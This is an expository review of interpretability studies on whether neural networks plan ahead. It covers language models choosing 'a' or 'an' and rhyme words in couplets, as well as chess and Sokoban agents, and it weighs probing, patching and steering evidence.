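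The "accountant" features might also promote "an" directly, because the two often occur together. The model would then need only a general tendency to write an article, and no step to work out which article suits the noun. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while freezing all the others, which left only their direct effects. Removing the features did less harm, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of their influence therefore passes through other features, such as those that promote "an".

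In a further test, the researchers boosted the same features in the middle of children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. This fits the account above, since the planned noun seems to affect the article mainly when the model is already about to write one.

The number of active planning features also helps explain why the medium-sized models had mixed results. In the "an" cases, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer of these features active when they failed than when they succeeded. The smallest models had few active in either case, and the 14-billion-parameter model had many in both. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, so models develop it only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their training loss.

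### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The results were weaker in Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. For example, "El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es" ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") should continue with "el pulpo" ("the octopus"). Across 411 nouns, recall of the feminine "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 60%. Removing or boosting planning features had little effect, mainly because few were active. Some of the active ones stood for the English word, which identifies the animal but lacks the gender needed to choose between "el" and "la". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3's limited ability in languages other than English and Chinese may explain the weaker results.

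The researchers also tested Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Horses, cows and birds each take a different one. Using ten sentences, the researchers suppressed the planning features for one sentence's noun and boosted those from another. The measure word changed to match the new noun in about 20% of cases in the smallest model and in up to 52% in larger ones. Direct effects alone produced roughly half this effect, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns.

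Ten sentences is a small sample, but the design fills a gap in the English experiments. The researchers keep the text the same and replace one planned word with another, and the earlier word often changes to match the new one. Boosting random features can't test for this kind of match.

### How the sound of the next word reaches the article

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the next word, which text doesn't show directly. "Hour" takes "an" and "university" takes "a", despite their spelling. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied how three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters make this choice.

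The researchers first trained a linear classifier on token embeddings to distinguish words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound. The training words all had regular spelling, like "apple" and "banana". They then tested the classifier on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", and it got 41 of 41, 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 right in the three models. When they removed the direction the classifier used from every embedding, a new classifier could no longer distinguish the two groups.

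The next experiment used 500 artificial words, each an embedding with an adjustable amount d of this vowel direction. The model had to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a" followed by the artificial word. As d increased, the model's preference moved from "a" to "an". It can't have memorised articles for new words, so it must use the vowel direction. But the word was in the prompt, so this experiment doesn't show how the model handles a noun it has yet to choose.

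Kim and Lee used a version of the Future Lens method to predict upcoming nouns in Wikipedia sentences. They trained a linear map from the hidden state just before a noun's article to the state from which the model predicts the noun. In late layers, the correct noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90% of the time, well above the rate for randomly chosen positions. These cases are easier than average because the researchers kept only those in which the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the noun, or for both tokens at the random positions.

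They then traced the vowel direction v back through the map to get a direction s in the earlier state, and replaced the state's component along s:

s = Wᵀv / |Wᵀv|

h′ = h − (h · s)s + αs

Setting α to its average for the other article flipped the model's choice in 84% to 90% of cases at the best layers. Kim and Lee conclude that the model predicts the noun and uses its sound to choose the article.

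Another explanation is possible. By the late layers, the state may already contain the choice between "a" and "an", which reveals whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. A map trained to forecast the noun could learn to use that choice. Tracing the vowel direction back would then lead to the article choice, and changing that would flip the article even if the model had forecast no noun. Kim and Lee acknowledge that their map is an outside probe and doesn't identify the model's exact computation. Hanna and Ameisen's evidence is stronger on this point because they intervened on features for the noun and found that the effect on the article passed through other features.

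The two studies seem to disagree about small models, since the smallest Qwen-3 models never wrote "an". How the examples were chosen probably explains much of the disagreement. Kim and Lee kept only sentences in which the model chose correctly, and a Wikipedia passage often makes the noun obvious. Hanna and Ameisen's models had to infer the noun from a definition.

Kim and Lee also asked the models directly whether an artificial word began with a vowel or a consonant sound. Changing the vowel direction, which had reliably shifted the models' choice of article, had only weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. Therefore, a model's answers to questions about a word may not reveal the information it uses to write.

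### Features that respond to the word everywhere

Hanna and Ameisen note that their planning features appear to stand for a word in any context. The "accountant" feature may be active when the model reads "accountant" in a news story, when it is about to write the word, or when the topic is bookkeeping. An active feature is therefore not enough to show that the model has a plan.

At "is", the word "accountant" hasn't yet appeared, so the feature can't be a record of having read that word, but it could be a record of the description. "Someone who handles financial records" means roughly the same as "accountant", so the phrase might activate the feature whatever the model was going to write. To test this, a researcher could keep the description but ask for a job title beginning with "b", so that the answer became "bookkeeper". The "accountant" feature would be following the description if it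 stayed just as active, and the answer if it gave way to a feature for "bookkeeper".

In the dogs example, too, a feature for "1" may represent the number of dogs left, which is a fact about the situation, rather than specifically the word the model will write. Similarly, in the maze experiments, activity that seemed to predict a turn could have represented a belief about where the food was.

The definition of latent planning doesn't require a feature used only for planning. For example, a representation of the number of dogs qualifies if it causes the model to write both "is" and "1". This seems reasonable, since people also use the same concept to understand a word and to decide to say it. But it means that researchers have to identify planning case by case, from what a feature does at a particular position, and can't compile a list of planning features once and then watch for them.

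### One unit or two words

The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single item that spans more than one token, like "New York". Writing "an" would then be the first step in producing that item, and would involve no more planning than writing "New" before "York".

Hanna and Ameisen answer with the subtraction task. A model is much less likely to store "is 1" as a unit, yet features for "1" promote "is" much as features for "accountant" promote "an". This reply is persuasive but not decisive, because "there is 1" is also a common phrase. The Chinese results have the same weakness, since a measure word and its noun often occur together.

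Adjectives would provide a better test, because the article has to suit the adjective rather than the noun, as in "an experienced bookkeeper" and "a certified accountant". A model that stored each noun with its article would tend to get these wrong, while a model that plans would have to represent the adjective as well as the noun and match the article to the adjective. Success would still show planning over only a few tokens, whereas a poet who has chosen "night" at the line break has to remember it for a whole line.

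## Rhyming couplets: where the coming rhyme is held and whether it is used

In a couplet, a model could choose the rhyming word a whole line before writing it. An experimenter can change the hidden state at separate positions, such as the word to be matched ("fright"), the line break or partway through the second line, and see which change alters the ending.

Changing the model's state at the line break is easier to interpret than changing it at "fright". If changing only the state at the line break changes the rhyme, that state must carry something that later positions use. A change at "fright" can affect the rhyme by two routes, because later words may attend to "fright" directly or to the line break, which has attended to "fright".

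### A rabbit at the line break

Researchers at Anthropic published the first causal evidence of rhyme planning in 2025, using the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes how the researchers traced "rabbit" back to the line break, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line. The features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a transcoder whose features can each contribute to several later layers.

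The researchers then intervened at one position at a time, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green" that they had found in another poem. The final word became more likely to change only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word in 70% of cases.

*What's the plan?* reports that suppressing the "rabbit" features also changed the words before the rhyme, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. A comparison with a starving animal suits "rabbit" but not "habit", so the features had apparently shaped the middle of the line as well as its end. This result meets both conditions for latent planning.

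A memory of the first line's sound can't easily explain these results. "Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it", so the sound alone doesn't favour either word, and "green" doesn't rhyme with the first line. The injected word also came at the end of the line, several words after the intervention.

But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a word that the researchers inserted, and it may follow words it chose itself more or less often. The model and the transcoder are both proprietary, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment.

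Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar result in a later model, with descriptions that show Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". This is weaker evidence than the earlier interventions, because a describing model that can read "carrot" and "grab it" from the hidden state could guess "rabbit" even if the state held no plan.

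### Reading the rhyme at each position

Ma and Rui looked for the same thing in the open model families Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second line of each, and had each model write a new one by greedy decoding. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the closing word from the hidden state at one layer and one position, and tested them on the other 200.

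In the largest model of each family, probes at the last word of the first line and at the line break did much better than probes at any position in the second line. Probes at those two positions also did far better than the general-text probes, which had done no better than word frequencies at a similar distance (eight tokens).

Ma and Rui take this contrast as evidence that the models build a representation of the future word when the task demands one. The contrast does show that hidden states don't generally reveal words so far ahead. But the first line of a couplet fixes the sound of a word eight tokens later, and ordinary text rarely fixes anything so precisely at that distance. A predictor that used only the text would so also do better on couplets than on ordinary text, and the study doesn't include one.

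Comparing positions reveals more about the models. A model can attend to "fright" from the first word of the second line just as it can from the line break, yet the rhyme is harder to read from its state at that first word. In Gemma-3, the line-break probe's lead over a probe one token later grew from 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model to 38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line-break probe had no clear lead in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but it had one in the largest models. Larger models therefore seem to gather information about the rhyme at the line break, whether or not they use it there.

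### Replacing the state at the line break

For the patching experiments, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Each prompt included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". After patching a state from one prompt into the other, they sampled 20 endings for each pair and counted how many rhymed with the first line of the prompt the state came from. In one successful case, the "fright" prompt produced "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

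In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word worked well in the early layers, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the endings (95% interval: 48% to 78%).

A patch at a given layer can influence later positions only through the layers above it. The drop at the last word therefore means the layers above 30 no longer get much of the rhyme from that word, and the rise at the line break means they get it from the line break instead. A patch at the line break in an early layer has little effect, presumably because attention around layers 28 to 30 then brings in the original sound from "fright".

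No other model showed this handoff. The table gives the share of endings that changed to the other prompt's rhyme when the researchers replaced the states in all layers at one position.

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 0% |
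| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B are the clearest cases of a state that predicts the rhyme but isn't used to produce it. In both models, probes could identify the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break, but replacing that entire state almost never changed how the next line ended. The models instead relied on the rhyme word already in the text.

Five pairs of prompts are a small sample, and the share of redirected endings in Gemma-3-27B at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. But a larger steering experiment supported the same conclusion. Ma and Rui computed average differences between ten rhyme sounds from 1,000 prompts and added them at one position. At the line break in Gemma-3-27B, this produced the intended rhyme in 85% to 95% of cases across layers 30 to 40. It had no detectable effect there in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B.

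### Five attention heads that carry the sound

To find out how the rhyme sound reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui looked for attention heads that attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. Three of them put 95% to 99% of their attention on that word. Replacing the output of any single head, or of the top three together, changed nothing, but replacing the top five redirected 46% of the endings.

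A stricter version, called path patching, isolates the route through these heads in two steps. The researchers first ran the "fright" prompt, replacing only the state at "fright" with the one from "fear", and recorded what each head contributed at the line break. Then they ran the unmodified "fright" prompt and inserted those recorded contributions for the chosen heads. This changed only what those heads carried from the last word to the line break.

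The five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, redirected 57% of the endings this way. Replacing the whole state redirected 63%, so the heads achieved about 90% of the full effect, although the small sample makes this ratio very uncertain. Neither randomly chosen heads nor the feed-forward networks at the line break redirected any endings.

### Steering 23 models towards another rhyme

*What's the plan?* tested more models, 23 in all, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The study used ten groups of rhyming words and 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from "-ing" to "-ight", for example, the researchers added this vector to the hidden state at a single token:

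v = 1.5 × (average state for "-ight" lines − average state for "-ing" lines)

Adding the steering vector at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

The second of these agrees with Ma and Rui's result. The first shows that size isn't the only factor, because Gemma2 9B is smaller than Gemma-3-12B, in which Ma and Rui found no effect at the line break. Features in the models support these findings. Unlike the "-ight" feature in Gemma2 9B, a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming words but not to the line break after them.

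In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information into the second line. In four couplets, the researchers left out the steering vector and gave these two heads the outputs they would have had under steering. This recovered 59% to 93% of the vector's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads attend to both the last word of the first line and the line break, so the model can get the sound from either place. Gemma3 27B could still rhyme when the researchers blocked attention to one of these places, but not when they blocked both.

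Steering also changed the middle of the line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the middle leads up to the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the closing word, and had the model complete what was left. If the model still tends to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light", the middle words favour that ending even without a first line to rhyme with.

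All 23 models regenerated a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, and steered lines did nearly as well as unsteered ones. *What's the plan?* counts this as successful backward planning. However, "golden" can make "light" likely even if the model began to favour that ending only a word or two earlier. The poem's subject could also contribute. Lines that end in "-ight" may often be about darkness or lamps, and an average over such lines would carry some of that subject into the steered poem along with the sound.

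### Qwen-3 looks back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen examined couplets in Qwen-3 with the transcoder features they had used for "an accountant". They started from 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a perfect rhyme and about 80% with at least a matching vowel, as in "craze" and "page".

Feature circuits show how the larger models found their rhymes. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed," the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It showed little sign of having planned the ending when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the vowel and final consonant of "stayed" then became active in the second line and made "laid" more likely. This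 is much like a model that looks back to "fright" only when it needs a rhyme.

The researchers next multiplied the sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those from another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning, because a representation in the first line causes the later rhyme.

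To test for backward planning, they compared the second lines that a model wrote with and without steering towards a new rhyme. They cut off the last word of each line and had the model finish both, steering it towards the new rhyme each time. If the steered line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have been more likely to produce it there. Steering had changed the middle of the line, but the model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme after the steered words than after the original ones.

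In a small minority of couplets, features for a specific coming word did become active early, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers boosted such features in children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, such as "had a recurring dream". The effect depended heavily on how strongly the researchers boosted the feature. These features may be plans that cover a short phrase.

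### A replication and its correction

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) first reported that the Claude result replicates in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem without its last word. Its third line was "She wandered in the dark about," and its fourth began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for "-out" and added one for "around", at one position at a time. The probability of "around" stayed near 0.00000005 for interventions at every position except one, where it rose to 0.46.

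That position was the final token of the prompt, where the model was about to write the rhyme. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, it had been the line break. In a note added in July 2026, Jacopin corrected the claim, saying that the small models reproduce an effect confined to one position, but that the line break plays no causal role in them.

*Planning or Improvisation?*, from September 2026, reports the experiments behind the correction, which used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Across 444 combinations of prompt and injected feature, no intervention at a line break raised the probability of the target word more than about threefold, from a very small starting value. The jump at the final token was partly generic. Randomly chosen features also had their largest effects there, though much smaller ones, because a change at that position directly affects the next word.

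A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also cut the poems at the last line break and let the models write the whole final line. Steering at the line break then strongly affected the line's first word instead of its rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected "around" became the first word in 703 of 720 samples. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, usually put the injected word at the end of the line.

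This experiment also shows how a measurement can make a model appear to plan. Steering seemed to raise the number of lines ending in the "around" rhyme group from 21 to 38 out of 720. But in many of those lines, the intervention had already caused the model to write "around", and the model then repeated it or something like it. Once Jacopin excluded lines that contained the injected word, none of the steered lines ended in that rhyme group, compared with 17 of the unsteered ones.

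Jacopin chose the features by the words they promote, which favours features that act on the next token and could miss a plan stored in another form. A final experiment therefore used no features. It took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, and replaced the state at the line break, in every layer, with the one from the other poem. Of 1,260 new lines in Gemma 2 2B, 11 took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The two states differed, so the state at the line break recorded something about the word before it, but the model made no detectable use of this for the rhyme.

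Nainani and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving Gemma-2-2B the same carrot line Anthropic had used. The model continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No features met their two criteria for planning, and the features that promoted "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word. The circuit for "habit" combined features for its sounds with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", and these were apparently enough to pick the word at the last moment.

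### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a plan. *What's the plan?* describes implicit planning as universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, while Ma and Rui find an active planning site in one of fourteen models. Their measurements mostly agree. In both studies, changing the state at the last word of the first line usually redirects the rhyme, and changing it at the line break redirects the rhyme in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3.

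*What's the plan?* treats an effect at the first line's last word as evidence that the model represents the planned rhyme there, but Ma and Rui treat it as use of a word the model has read. Ma and Rui's reading is more convincing, because even a model that never plans has to get the rhyme sound from that word.

The two tests for backward planning also measure different things. Regeneration checks whether a line favours its own rhyme more than chance would, and a single well-chosen word near the end can be enough to pass. Hanna and Ameisen test whether a steered line favours the new rhyme more than the original line does. Qwen-3 can therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

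Other differences are probably real differences between models. With the same method and kind of prompt, patching at the line break fails in Llama-3.1-70B but succeeds in Gemma-3-27B. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training explains this. Claude 3.5 Haiku may plan in a way that none of these open models does, but this is hard to establish because the methods differed. Anthropic's researchers traced which features had led to the last word of a finished line, and Jacopin had no such tool for the small models.

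### A new rhyme may come from a changed memory

Even in Gemma-3-27B, the patching results don't show that the model has chosen a word at the line break. The five heads might copy the sound of "fright" to the line break, where later positions read it. Replacing the state there with one from the "fear" prompt would change the sound they read, and the model would then write "appear" even if it chose that word only at the end of the line.

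In this account, the line break holds a retrospective code, perhaps a pre-cached one, that happens to sit one or two tokens after the word it records. The five heads fit this account well, since they attend almost entirely to the word already read. Ma and Rui also say that further experiments are needed to show whether the model normally reads the representation at the line break or is influenced by it only when researchers insert it.

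The same doubt applies to the forward planning that Hanna and Ameisen report. The features they changed stand for the vowel and consonant of a word the model had just read. Changing them may have altered the model's record of the first line, with the model finding a matching word only later, as its circuit suggests.

A better test keeps the rhyme sound the same and changes only the word. *What's the plan?* did this by steering between "night" and "light". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, and the researchers kept those for which the model ended on the intended word at least 80% of the time. They then took the average difference in activations between the two sets of lines and added it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". The probability of the chosen word changed by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3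 27B.

The sound of "tight" can't explain that change, so the line break in Gemma3 27B can apparently carry something more specific than a rhyme, though not necessarily a choice of word. First lines that strongly suggest "night" are also likely to be about darkness, and making a poem darker would favour "night" even in a model that picks its rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The researchers also had only a handful of suitable first lines on each side and tested a single new one.

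### Separating the sound, the subject and the word

A patching experiment could distinguish between these by using first lines that all end in "fright" but reliably lead the model to different closing words. Some lines would be about stars and others about lamps, and each subject would need lines that lead to "night" and lines that lead to "light", so that the subject and the closing word vary independently. The experimenter would then replace the state at the line break in one run with the state from another, the donor run.

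If the new ending follows the donor's closing word whatever the donor's subject, the line break holds a choice of closing word. If it follows the subject, the line break holds a record of what the first line was about. If the ending doesn't change, the line break may hold only the rhyme sound, which is the same in every run. Each first line would have to lead to one particular closing word nearly every time. Otherwise, random sampling during the second line, after the line break, would determine the closing word.

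The middle of the line needs its own check. The experimenter could remove the first line and the closing word from each patched couplet, as in the regeneration test, and compare how likely the unpatched model is to write "night" or "light" next. The table shows the expected results for four kinds of state at the line break.

| What the line break holds | Donor with a different sound | Donor with the same sound but a different closing word | Middle of the line after the second patch |
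|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the sound that nothing uses | rhyme stays | word stays | no shift |
| A memory of the sound that later words use | rhyme changes | word stays | no shift |
| A chosen word that affects only the ending | rhyme changes | word changes | no shift |
| A plan | rhyme changes | word changes | favours the new word |

Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B match the first row so far. Gemma-3-27B has passed the test in the first column, so it could match any of the last three rows, and the "night" and "light" experiment gives some reason to think it matches a row after the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku's switch from "a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit" looks like the last row, but the evidence comes from suppressing features in a few examples.

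Gemma3 27B can still rhyme when it can't attend to the line break, so it may keep a second copy of its choice at "fright". After a negative result, the experimenter should repeat the patch at the line break and "fright" together. Because all the first lines end in "fright", this would still leave the sound unchanged, and a memory of that sound couldn't explain a new closing word.

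## Networks trained to act: separating the present position from moves to come

Many words could complete a couplet, so researchers have to let the model finish it to find out which word it favours. A chess puzzle, by contrast, has a single winning move, and a chess program can compute the moves that should follow it before researchers examine the network. The current position is just as well defined, because the board shows nearly everything that matters for the next move.

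Games also make it easier to separate a network's representation of the present position from its preparation for later moves. A researcher can move one pawn so that the position looks almost the same but calls for different moves. Another option is to build a level with two routes to the goal and try to make the network take the other route without changing the level. As with text, researchers must still ask what the network has worked out from its input and whether it uses the result.

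### A robot in a rat's maze

Zou, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroevolution of a Recurrent Neural Network for Spatial and Working Memory*, analysed a simulated robot as a neuroscientist would analyse a rat. The robot had to visit four rewards in a maze of T-junctions, returning home after each one, and lost points for repeating a path. Fifty recurrent units drove its wheels, with their activity at each step depending partly on their activity at the step before. An evolutionary algorithm set the weights, and the researchers studied the best robot from each of five runs.

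For each path, the researchers averaged the units' activity in every small square of the maze over 15 trials, then matched the activity from five further trials to the nearest average. Before the first junction, this method was right 41% of the time about which of the four paths the robot would take, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the second junction, where two paths remained, it was right 77% of the time on one side of the maze and 69% on the other. On the way home, it was right 47% and 55% of the time about which of two paths the robot had just taken, no better than guessing.

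The network therefore seems to have a prospective code and no retrospective one. But a robot that avoids repeating its last path needs some trace of where it has been, and Zou and colleagues conclude that the network must have had one. Any information about the last path that is available at home must have been present throughout the trip back, either in the network's activity or in the robot's position and heading.

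The decoder could easily have missed such a trace. It compares whole patterns of activity and weights every unit equally, so large variation in some units can mask a small but reliable difference in others. It also averages activity over all the time the robot spends in a square, which would blur a code that changes quickly. A trained probe might have detected the trace.

The argument from the task is also limited, because the robots could earn much of their score without memory. Scrambling the recurrent weights at every step, which should destroy nearly all memory, lowered the average score only from 3.65 to 2.95 out of 5. The drop suggests that the robots used some memory.

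The prospective result also calls for caution because each robot had its own preferred order of paths. Three of the five, for example, tended to take the first reward's path after the fourth's. A record of the last path would therefore help to predict the next one, as it does for a rat that alternates correctly. The best work on splitter cells varies the last and next paths independently, but this study didn't.

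### The square where a piece will land

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass and still plays far better than most amateurs. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a token, with its own hidden state. Attention runs in both directions, unlike in a language model. The original network also receives earlier board positions, so the researchers retrained it to use only the current one, which rules out a memory of earlier moves.

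The dataset consists of 22,500 puzzles, selected from 900,000, that Leela solves but that are hard for a much smaller network. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each side's turn separately.

For each puzzle, the researchers looked for a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that made Leela abandon the winning move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the hidden state of one square with its state from the altered board. They measured the change in the log odds of the correct first move:

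log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Replacing the state of the third move's target square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's target and the altered square, 61 squares remain. Replacing the state of the most influential of these in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information back from the third move to the first. When the researchers cut only the link through which the first move's target attends to the third move's target, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had much less effect.

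Other heads match how particular pieces move. In the example, "rook heads" link h4 to the squares that a rook on h4 could reach. Jenner and colleagues looked at the piece that makes the third move and blocked its heads from carrying information out of the move's target square, except to the piece's starting square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads to work out what the piece would do after it reached the target square.

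Finally, a probe that was given the first move's target square predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. A random copy is a weak baseline, but the choice of puzzles provides a better one, because the smaller network gave each of the player's moves, including the third, a probability of at most 10%. Therefore, not every network that sees the board can easily find these moves, although nobody trained the smaller one to predict moves in advance.

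The results depend on the kind of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. Before selection, the share was 47%. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining puzzles, where cutting the single link also mattered less than cutting all the others.

Leela's look-ahead meets only half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning. Its representation of the rook move shapes an earlier move, which is backward planning. But after Black replies, the network processes the new board without any internal state from the previous turn, so the earlier representation can't directly cause the rook move. It can only help to reach a position in which that move wins.

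### Longer lines and rejected ones

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes could still read the seventh move better from Leela than from a random network, but with low accuracy. Probes could also read the opponent's replies, but Cruz found no significant direct effect from patching the squares of those replies.

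In another 609 puzzles, Leela was split about evenly between two first moves, each starting a different line of play. Replacing its internal state at the target square of one line's third move often made it more likely to start the other line. This is better evidence that Leela considers alternatives than any result from puzzles with a single good line.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can also look ahead along a line it doesn't play. They worked out which move the network would choose after each layer if the later layers added nothing. In 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", the winning move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output.

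Jenner and colleagues' three tests gave similar results on the forgotten puzzles. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, and both patching and cutting the single link still lowered the odds of the winning move. The late layers seem to override that move in favour of safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

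A future move can therefore be decoded from the network's internal state and influence its output, yet belong to a line of play the network doesn't choose. Such activity isn't a prospective code in the strict sense, because it doesn't track what the network is about to do. An observer who treated it as Leela's plan would predict the wrong moves.

### Routes that improve while the board stays the same

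In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies have examined DRCs, networks that carry their hidden state from one move to the next. The version they focus on has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It learned to play by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game.

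In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a box will later be pushed off each square, and in which direction. They trained others to predict whether the player will later step onto the square, and from which side. Both kinds of probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, and they did far better than probes given the raw board around it. Over a whole level, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

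The raw-board baseline is weak, because a linear probe applied to a few squares can't compute a route. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers held the player still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes through its layers. Over those steps, the probes became steadily better at predicting what the player would do later. The board didn't change, so a mere record of it should not have become more informative.

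Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Making the network wait six extra steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. The network also walks the player in circles early in a level, which gives it more time, even though every step lowers the score. Making it wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these circles.

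### Making the player take the long way

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the hidden state at squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move at the start of the long route, without changing the board. They counted a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

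| Layer changed | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between probes, so part of the effect may come from any disturbance to the network. But the trained directions did much better at every layer. The present position is identical in both cases and only the route differs, a separation that is hard to arrange with couplets.

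Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more demanding version on difficult standard levels, changing one step at a time. Their box probe redirected the push in 49.3% of cases on average, and in 82.5% when they tried all three other directions and counted a success if any worked. The player probe predicted the player's moves fairly well, with an F1 of 72.3%, but its corresponding success rates were only 7.1% and 20.7%.

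A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), explains much of this gap. The researchers stopped using probes and inspected the hidden state's 96 channels, each of which has one number per square. They identified 59 "path channels", which become active where a box or the player will move in a particular direction. The channels for the player's route affect its moves only when it isn't pushing a box. The researchers also found that the earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

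The researchers tested the path channels by erasing what each had stored from the previous step. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, they also tried erasing a random 37 of them, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

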